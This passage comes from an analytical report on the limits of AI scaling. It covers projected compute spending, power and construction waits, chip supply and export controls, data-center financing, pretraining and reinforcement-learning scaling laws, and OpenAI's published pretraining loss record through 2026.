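| 2028 | $6.3 trillion (5.4%) | $3.7 trillion (3.2%) |
| 2029 | $15.6 trillion (14%) | $7.1 trillion (6.2%) |
| 2030 | $39 trillion (34%) | $13.7 trillion (12%) |

Spending on both paths passes 1% of world output in early 2027, and by 2030 it is implausibly high unless AI has made the world economy much larger. Steady improvement in chips delays the problem by only about a year, since spending on the second path in 2029 is close to spending on the first in 2028. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is too fast to last with or without better chips, so Dettmers's claim about stalled GPUs has less effect on when that growth ends than it seems to in his essay.

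The cost of a single site would take longer to reach 1% of a year's world output. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, so building Colossus 2 today would cost about $36 billion. If the largest site grows 2.5-fold a year from there, its cost reaches 1% of world output in mid-2030 with flat price-performance, and around the start of 2032 with the 30% improvement.

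Actual spending is growing by about 70% a year, more slowly than either path in the table. The amount of compute sold has still grown 2.5-fold a year because price-performance has recently improved by about 49% a year, helped by the move to Blackwell. If price-performance improved at its usual 30% a year, compute sold would grow 2.2-fold a year.

Compute would keep accumulating even if spending stopped growing. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, three times the total of a year earlier. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, the total will reach about 53 million. If annual spending then froze while chips improved by 30% a year, the total would reach about 225 million by the end of 2029, more than four times the 2026 total, assuming old chips stay in use. Without any improvement in chips, it would reach about 150 million. Progress from adding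 compute would slow in both cases, but developers could keep training larger models for several years.

### How much more the leading developers can take

OpenAI's data centers drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, allowing for better chips. The estimates for other developers are more tentative, but OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half.

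These companies can therefore increase their compute faster than the chip industry expands supply for a while, by outbidding other users. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and hold about 80% after five years, because their own compute quadruples every year while the total triples. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, the newer estimate, they reach that share in three years, at the end of 2028. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the total supply. Continuing to quadruple it would then require total spending to more than double every year.

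They were still taking a larger share in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI, its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Competition for chips has also raised prices. By May, renting a GPU for an hour cost about 30% more than at the start of the year, so better chips did not make compute cheaper for developers that rent it.

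### Power and construction time

If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, electricity use grows about 1.8-fold a year. AI already draws tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares to the demand of New York State. Four more years of growth at that rate would increase AI's power draw tenfold.

Electricity is a small part of the bill, however. A one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and about $0.9 billion a year to run, including electricity. If the owner writes off the building and equipment over five years, doubling the operating expenses raises the total yearly cost by only about a tenth. Developers can therefore afford expensive generators if they can get them soon enough, and power limits them mainly by how long they have to wait for it.

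The waits get longer as projects get bigger. A 2025 analysis by Epoch AI estimated them for different levels of investment:

| Step | Investment by one developer | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
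| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Every tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year of waiting. The analysis assumes that investors are too unsure of the returns to pay for a thousandfold increase at once, so they fund one step and wait to see what it earns before deciding on the next. Compute therefore grows more slowly as the waits get longer. At OpenAI's growth rate at the time, 2.2-fold a year, one developer would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but the waits delayed that to about 2035.

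Growth has sped up since then. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's figure. Builders can also shorten the waits, as xAI did when it finished the first Colossus data center in 122 days. But nobody has built a large chip factory that quickly. According to the analysis, that step would come at investment levels well above today's, so its main prediction remains untested.

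### Chips, memory and export controls

Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip production in 2025, while the supply of processors themselves did not, according to Epoch AI. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. The memory wall that slows a running model therefore also limits chip production. Factories can still expand output quickly where they have prepared for it. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, and the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

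American export controls affect who gets the chips more than how many there are. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to this computing power, unnamed sources told The Business Times (November 2026). The controls could end fast scaling in China while it continues in the United States.

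### Finance

The hyperscalers have paid for most of the construction from their own profits, but according to Advisor Perspectives (2026), their combined capital spending began to exceed their operating cash flow in the second quarter of 2026, one quarter earlier than Epoch AI had projected. Wall Street's forecast of AI capital spending for the year rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July. Amazon's twelve-month free cash flow, the money left after investment, had fallen to $1.2 billion, from about $26 billion a year earlier.

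The gap between spending and cash flow widens quickly at current growth rates. If both start at $730 billion, a year later spending is $1.24 trillion and cash flow is $0.90 trillion, so the companies need about $340 billion in outside funding. The year after that, they need $1 trillion.

Lenders had so far been willing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a plan that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. The largest part works like this:

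1. Investors commit $34.5 billion to a company set up for the purpose, which buys more than a gigawatt of TPU systems.
2. Anthropic leases the systems for five years, and its payments repay the debt.
3. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit of $29 billion.
4. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The unprotected $4.5 billion, which investors get back last, pays 8.5%.

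Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The best evidence is the unprotected part of the debt, where lenders took most of the risk on Anthropic themselves. But that part is only 13% of the total, and the rest depends on Broadcom, a supplier that profits from the sale. If AI companies ran into trouble together, Broadcom could lose its customers and have to pay their debts at the same time.

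Epoch AI published this in August, before AI shares fell. The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. An index of chip stocks fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. (December 2026). Reuters (November 2026) listed financing and the returns on AI spending among investors' worries. The effect on construction will be delayed, because much of the money for the next year is already committed. Anthropic's lenders, for example, had agreed to pay out about $24 billion by the summer of 2027. If credit stays tight, the data centers that would have opened in 2028 and later will be affected first. Of all the constraints, finance could most easily make Dettmers nearly right about the date, though for a reason that has little to do with the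 physics of chips.

### Forecasts to 2031

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI forecast that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by the end of the decade. That would be as large an increase in compute over GPT-4 as GPT-4 was over GPT-2. GPT-4 is commonly estimated to have used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2023, so the largest run would have to grow about 3.2-fold a year to reach the forecast level. At that rate it would have been about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP when Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶. Growth has kept up with the forecast so far, but the hardest years are still to come.

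The hardware for such a run also looks attainable. A three-month run at 40% utilization would need about 32 million H100-equivalents, a seventh of the chips that would exist at the end of 2029 if spending stayed flat and chips improved by 30% a year. At 17% utilization, it would need a third of them, much more than any one developer has now.

One forum author has projected the largest pretraining run for each year, assuming three months of training at 40% utilization:

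| Year of the model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Power for the run (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 0.3 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 3 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 5 |
| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 11 |

Compute grows almost fourfold a year until 2028 and about 2.2-fold a year after that, so this path reaches Epoch AI's figure roughly a year late. The 2028 number is plausible given current construction, since a training run on all of Hyperion would use 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP under the same assumptions. The later numbers are much less certain because they depend on one developer growing from 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027 to 40 at the end of 2030. At today's $38 billion per gigawatt, the additional 30 gigawatts would cost about $1.1 trillion.

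A shortage of training data could reduce the value of this compute. The projection assumes 200 trillion tokens of unique data, but the 2028 model would ideally use 900 trillion and the 2031 model 3,000 trillion. *Slowdown After 2028* points out that even a model of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP could use 400 trillion tokens, more than the estimated 240 trillion in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Developers can repeat data about five times with little loss, so the shortage would reduce the gains from scaling before ending them.

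### What a slowdown would do to dates

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. It measures progress by the time horizon, a statistic from the research organization METR. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that AI agents complete half of the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

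In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute, and new ideas may get harder to find. If training and experiments grow at the same rate, the result is

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. λ measures how strongly an increase in experimental compute speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If all three are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

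If compute growth drops from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, it falls to 66% of the old rate on a logarithmic scale, so task length doubles every 10.6 months instead of every seven. Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month then takes 3.9 years instead of 2.6.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which spending growth slows around 2028. With that slowdown, agents would be able to do one-month tasks in 2033, four years later than if the earlier trend had continued. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because more of the progress would have to come after the slowdown begins.

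There is moderate evidence that γ is constant. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A shared slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizons that remained after accounting for other differences. The gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models, but part of this effect disappeared after correcting for how much data each model was trained on.

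A bigger problem is that time horizons have doubled about every four months since 2024, but compute growth has not sped up to match. Reinforcement learning probably caused much of this, and if it was a one-time gain, the old relationship may return. The model also assumes that compute, not research labor, limits the discovery of new algorithms, so it excludes the possibility that AI researchers could improve AI quickly on a fixed stock of chips. If they can, a slowdown in 2028 would cause a delay much shorter than four years.

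## Controlled experiments on scaling language models

To measure how much extra compute improves language models, researchers train many models that differ in size, data or method, then fit a curve to the results. For loss, these experiments confirm Dettmers's premise that linear progress needs exponential resources. By the standard fits, halving the part of the loss that training can remove takes roughly 50 to 90 times the compute. But a small drop in loss can let a model do much longer tasks, and better data and methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given result.

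### The formula and its early fits

The standard scaling law for pretraining is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of that probability. At a loss of 2, the probability is typically about 14%.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
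- E is the floor, the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training.
- A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. The exponents α and β determine how fast each term shrinks.

Training compute is about 6 × N × D. If a developer splits it optimally between model size and data, the formula reduces to the simpler one in the introduction, which has a single term for compute.

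Two early papers made scaling laws a standard tool, and later work has corrected the numbers in both. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell along smooth curves that had no floor, and it made little difference whether a network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending extra compute mainly on larger models. With ten times the compute, a model should be 5.5 times larger but train on only 1.8 times as much text. Models of the time fit this pattern. GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

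Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and analyzed the results in three ways:

1. They kept the model size fixed, varied the length of training and recorded the lowest loss that any model reached at each level of compute.
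2. They kept compute fixed at nine levels and looked for the best model size at each.
3. They fitted the formula above to all the final losses.

All three methods indicated that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues had missed this partly because they used the same learning-rate schedule for every run. The schedule gradually shrinks the adjustments to the parameters, and a short run on a schedule designed for a longer one ends with a higher loss than necessary. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The older Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher but did better on a large range of tasks.

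Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers often train smaller models on far more text because they are cheaper to run.

### What halving the loss costs

The exponents determine how much compute further progress requires, and Hoffmann and colleagues got theirs slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper by converting the color of each dot into a loss. The published formula did not fit these points well. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The refit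 lowered the recommended ratio from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20, which resolved a contradiction with the original paper's other two methods and with Chinchilla itself.

The exponents are α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849 in the original fit, and α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658 in the refit. The cost of halving the removable loss follows in three steps:

1. To halve A/N^α, the model has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/α).
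2. To halve B/D^β, the training data has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/β).
3. Compute is proportional to N × D, so it grows by the product of the two factors.

| | Growth in model size | Growth in data | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 7.7 | 11.4 | 88 |
| Refit | 7.3 | 6.7 | 49 |

Under the refit, two halvings take about 2,400 times the compute and three take about 116,000 times. Each halving removes only half as much loss as the one before. One halving takes about 2.4 years if training compute grows fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, and about five years if growth slows to 2.2-fold a year.

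These factors depend on the text and models in the experiment. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used different text and much smaller models, with at most 29 million parameters. They found an exponent for compute of 0.093, so a halving takes about 1,700 times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent was 0.050, the same as the illustrative value in the introduction, so a halving takes about a million times the compute. Their curve has no floor, so this factor is for halving the whole loss.

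Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, points out that scaling laws count compute in operations, whose cost depends on hardware, algorithms and systems. To keep progress affordable, developers need to double efficiency repeatedly. Under the refit, each halving of the removable loss takes 5.6 doublings of compute, and any doubling that doesn't come from greater efficiency has to come from a bigger budget.

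### Newer versions of the formula

In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models, using roughly 3 million GPU-hours, and found that the benefit of extra data depends somewhat on model size. Their scaling law, Farseer, includes this dependence, while the Chinchilla formula treats the benefit as the same for every size. When they predicted larger runs from smaller ones, Farseer was off by 0.50% on average and the Chinchilla formula by 2.68%. Farseer also implies that the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute.

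Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, offer a simpler correction with a single extra constant, k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. With other values, size and data interact, and the experiments showed that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects add up to. In tests on runs well beyond the fitted range, the results depended on whose models the researchers used:

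| Formula | Average error on Li and colleagues' models | Average error on Videau and colleagues' models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| Farseer | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| Skaling | 2.3% | 0.7% |

Farseer's advantage almost disappeared when Videau and colleagues fitted it themselves, and Skaling's large advantage appeared only on its inventors' own models. The exact form of the scaling law is therefore unsettled. This matters for planning because, at the scale of frontier models, the best ratio of data to parameters differs about 100-fold between the Chinchilla formula and Skaling.

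All three formulas have diminishing returns, and they come from small experiments. The largest run in Li and colleagues' main grid used 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/100,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4.

### From loss to longer tasks

A scaling law predicts a model's loss but not which skills it will have at that loss, such as whether it could write a working program. The changes in loss are also small. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the refit gives a loss of 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor. Using 49 times the compute would lower the total to 1.90, a drop of 4%.

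Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show how a small improvement can have a large effect. Suppose a task consists of many steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task. The number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed |
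|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks ten times as long, though the gain would look like stagnation on a test of short questions.

At high accuracy, halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can complete. If the error rate fell in proportion to the removable loss, this doubling would take 49 times the compute. But METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and training compute that grows fivefold a year rises only about 2.6-fold in seven months. Error rates in software work must therefore have fallen much faster than scaling alone reduced the loss, probably because of better data, better methods and reinforcement learning.

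Sinha and colleagues also tested models on a task that needs no planning or knowledge. They gave the models a dictionary that assigned numbers to many common words. In every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones from the same family, with no sign that the benefit was shrinking. However, each family had at most four sizes, which was too few to fit a scaling law.

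The models also became less accurate over successive turns, whereas the formula assumes constant accuracy. The decline was partly due to their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later, and larger models were no less affected. This effect disappeared in models trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they answer. Such reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers. With it, GPT-5 handled 2,176, and Claude 4 Sonnet came second with 432.

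Adding numbers from a list is much simpler than real work, where a model can choose among many actions and undo some mistakes. Doing well at it is necessary for long tasks but far from sufficient.

The philosopher Toby Ord has used a similar model to explain why agents fail at long tasks. As *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarizes it, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. In this model, an agent that completes one-hour tasks half of the time would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks that take a person about 52 seconds.

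### Better data and better methods

A scaling law describes one training method and one body of text. Better methods and better text move the whole curve, so a model gets the same result with less compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure how much each contributed from 2019 to 2025.

For each year, the experiments used a published recipe for an open model and a public text dataset. The recipes, which ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, specified such things as the architecture and the method of adjusting the parameters. The earliest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Later datasets drew on the whole web and filtered it more cleverly. UltraFineWeb, for example, used a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

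Patel and Han then trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP for each model. Because the models had learned from different text, comparing losses would have been meaningless, so they compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They repeated runs with different random starting points to reduce the noise in these scores.

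At 10¹⁹ FLOP, training on 2025 text achieved the same score as training on 2019 text with 12.0 times less compute. Newer training recipes cut the compute needed by a further factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplied together, they reduced the compute needed about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

That is a large contribution compared with hardware. Suppose a developer's budget stays constant and chips do 30% more work per dollar each year. Getting the equivalent of 49 times the compute would then take about 15 years, or about 4.4 years if data and methods also improve 1.9-fold a year. Dettmers considers hardware and architecture but gives little weight to data, which was the largest source of improvement in this experiment.

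The result may not hold for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits greatly from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from text of mixed quality. Patel and Han also warn against dismissing the work on recipes, because much of it kept training stable on bigger models and longer runs, a benefit that barely shows up in experiments with small models.

### Methods that pay only at large scale

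Some methods that save little compute in small models save a great deal in large ones. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of this gain by removing improvements from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so all the changes since the LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, together reduced compute by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

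The benefit of switching from LSTMs to transformers grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the curves to the compute of typical 2023 models gives a factor of 352. Moving from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360. The first two gains, which depend on size, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

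The figure of 352 is an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude, so a small error in the exponent would change it a lot. Patel and Han's factor of 3.7 for recipes fits the finding that improvements to the transformer itself save less than tenfold in small models. The two papers disagree more about data, for which Gundlach and colleagues accepted an estimate of at most threefold.

If this pattern holds, a slowdown in compute would slow progress directly and also reduce what developers gain from new methods. They might miss the best ones, which can look useless in small tests. This supports Dettmers, whose argument treats efficiency and scale as separate sources of progress.

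Two replies make the problem look smaller. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit large scale precisely because developers were scaling up. With constant compute, they might look for other kinds of improvement. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that the size of the distortion depends on how often companies measure their progress. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in one year and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the next. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so the new ones seem 3.3 times as efficient, but at the first year's scale they are only 2.5 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison covers a decade of growth in compute, while a company that compares models every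 few months would overstate its progress only slightly. Davidson guesses that companies do compare models this often, but they have not published the data that would show whether he is right.

### When text runs short

The best use of compute in 2028 would require 4.5 times as much text as developers are likely to have, according to the projection in the previous section.

If the text runs out completely, D in the scaling law can't grow, and a larger model shrinks only the size term. Under the refit, the size and data terms are almost equal when a developer divides compute well, so even an infinitely large model would remove only about half of the remaining loss. The interaction that Videau and colleagues found makes the shortage somewhat worse, since size and data help most when they grow together.

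Repeating the text helps at first. If five passes were as good as five times as much new text, the data term would fall by about 45%. The benefit fades after many more passes. Strict filtering worsens the shortage because it leaves less text to repeat. Patel and Han cite evidence that dozens of passes over a small, excellent collection work less well than fewer passes over a larger, lower-quality one.

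One forum estimate, based on published experiments, is that a sparse model, such as a mixture of experts, needs a third of the compute of an ordinary model to reach the same loss if it uses an eighth of its parameters for each token. If it uses a thirtieth, it needs a sixth of the compute. But the ideal number of tokens per active parameter also rises, threefold and sixfold respectively, so the sparse model needs just as much text. A developer with a given amount of compute would therefore run short of text sooner with a sparse model.

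In the same estimate, repetition and a larger model each make up for part of the text shortage. A model that needs 4.5 times as much text as is available trains on that text about twice and is about twice as large as it would otherwise be. From 2026 to 2028, pretraining compute would grow 15-fold and greater sparsity would double its effect, for a total gain of 30-fold. The shortage would reduce that gain to perhaps 20-fold, though this is a guess.

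Developers can also train models on synthetic text, which other models write. Patel and Han did not test whether this works as well as new text from people. If it does not, the largest source of progress in their experiment will run out, because filtering the same web text cannot keep improving it forever. They also report a more hopeful point from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that many past improvements in data are of a kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different text and comparing the results.

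### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own answers, so it depends less on existing text, but it needs problems whose answers a program can check. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how RL scales. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on math problems. They held out 1,000 problems and regularly tested the model on them, with 16 attempts at each.

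The share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. With B = 2, close to the value for their best recipe, three times C_mid gives 90% of the gain and ten times gives 99%, so further compute adds almost nothing. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run correctly predicted the result at 100,000.

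A ceiling applies only to a particular model, method and set of problems, so it isn't necessarily worse for scaling than the slow decline of pretraining loss. Doing the last layer's arithmetic at 32-bit precision raised the ceiling of one recipe from 52% to 61%. Larger batches and longer answers also raised it. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Gains from pretraining therefore make RL more productive, and extrapolating either one alone will probably underestimate their combined effect.

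It is also hard to tell how near a ceiling is. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler law in which multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same amount to the score. Both fitted the data almost perfectly, since most runs end long before the curve flattens. Predictions for twice the compute were reliable in math but less so in coding and planning. But developers have increased RL compute more than tenfold between models, as OpenAI did from o1 to o3, and experiments that predict the effect of a doubling provide little evidence about such a large increase.

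### Ord's case against RL and long reasoning

Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that improving a model through reinforcement learning (RL) takes a very large amount of compute. The alternative is to let the model reason for longer, which uses more inference compute. He estimates that a gain requiring 100 times as much inference compute would require 10,000 times as much RL compute.

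The estimate comes from OpenAI's charts of scores on AIME, a math contest for strong high-school students. According to the essay version of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, 100 times more RL compute raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more compute. A later chart that included o3 showed scores rising from about 26% to 88% with the same 10,000-fold increase.

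Ord argues that progress has been rapid in recent years because RL started with very little compute. According to Khatri and colleagues' paper, DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute on RL for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, as on pretraining. Ten times as much RL would have raised the total by only a third. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expects further gains to come mostly from longer reasoning, which users have to pay for with every answer.

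Ord also considers the returns to pretraining poor. He told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, that halving the error takes "a million times as much compute". This matches Kaplan and colleagues' curve, which has no floor. The Chinchilla fits give a far smaller, though still large, factor for halving the removable loss. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, another essay in his series, Ord acknowledges that scaling has brought gains. He writes that a larger successor to GPT-2 produced qualitatively better text and seemed to grasp concepts that GPT-2 could not.

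Ord's argument about cost is sound as long as methods stay the same, but the factor of 10,000 is much less certain than it looks. It is based on one benchmark and one company's models, and Khatri and colleagues found that RL training recipes differ in both their efficiency and the highest performance they can reach. The comparison with inference is also somewhat unfair to RL, because RL teaches a model to make good use of long reasoning. One commenter on Ord's series argued that companies have a strong incentive to look for a more efficient method before scaling up the present one 1,000 times.

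The price of reasoning is also falling. In SemiAnalysis' tests, the GB200 produced DeepSeek R1's tokens 7 to 20 times more cheaply than the H100, so one generation of chips offset much of a hundredfold increase in reasoning. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* also raises the possibility of thresholds, where a single $100,000 query solves an open research problem that a $100 query cannot. If so, logarithmic returns would make long reasoning too expensive for everyday questions but not for the most valuable ones.

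Critics and defenders of scaling often mean different things by "diminishing returns". *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, an entry on the writer Gwern's website, proposes using the phrase only when models do worse than scaling laws predict. By that definition, the experiments here do not show diminishing returns. The main test is whether the largest models also perform as the laws predict, and developers' own loss records are the best evidence on this.

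## What developers' records of frontier models show

In December 2025 Dettmers called that year's gains from scaling unimpressive and wrote that scaling needed to do better in 2026 and 2027. OpenAI's records partly support his view of 2025, because its base models had barely improved at predicting text since GPT-4. But in 2026 the loss of OpenAI's models fell steeply, and the top score on Epoch AI's capability index rose faster than its earlier trend. The published records don't show how much of this improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

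### OpenAI's loss record

Developers usually keep the loss of their largest models secret. But *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the loss of 13 base models since GPT-3.5. A base model has been through pretraining but not reinforcement learning (RL). OpenAI tested all of them on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

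The last column converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the right token, e^(−loss):

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

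overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the losses of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the mathematics model. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the losses of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) gives the loss of the unreleased model.

The loss hardly changed between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released the day after Dettmers published his essay. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that almost all of OpenAI's other progress in those years came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. This curve would have been Dettmers's best evidence for a plateau if he had been able to see it.

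Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because few of the models came after February 2026, and other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten.

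Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. At the 2026 pace, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to that range in 2.5 to 4 months, or by early 2027. At the earlier pace, the same drop would take about 1.5 to 2.5 years.

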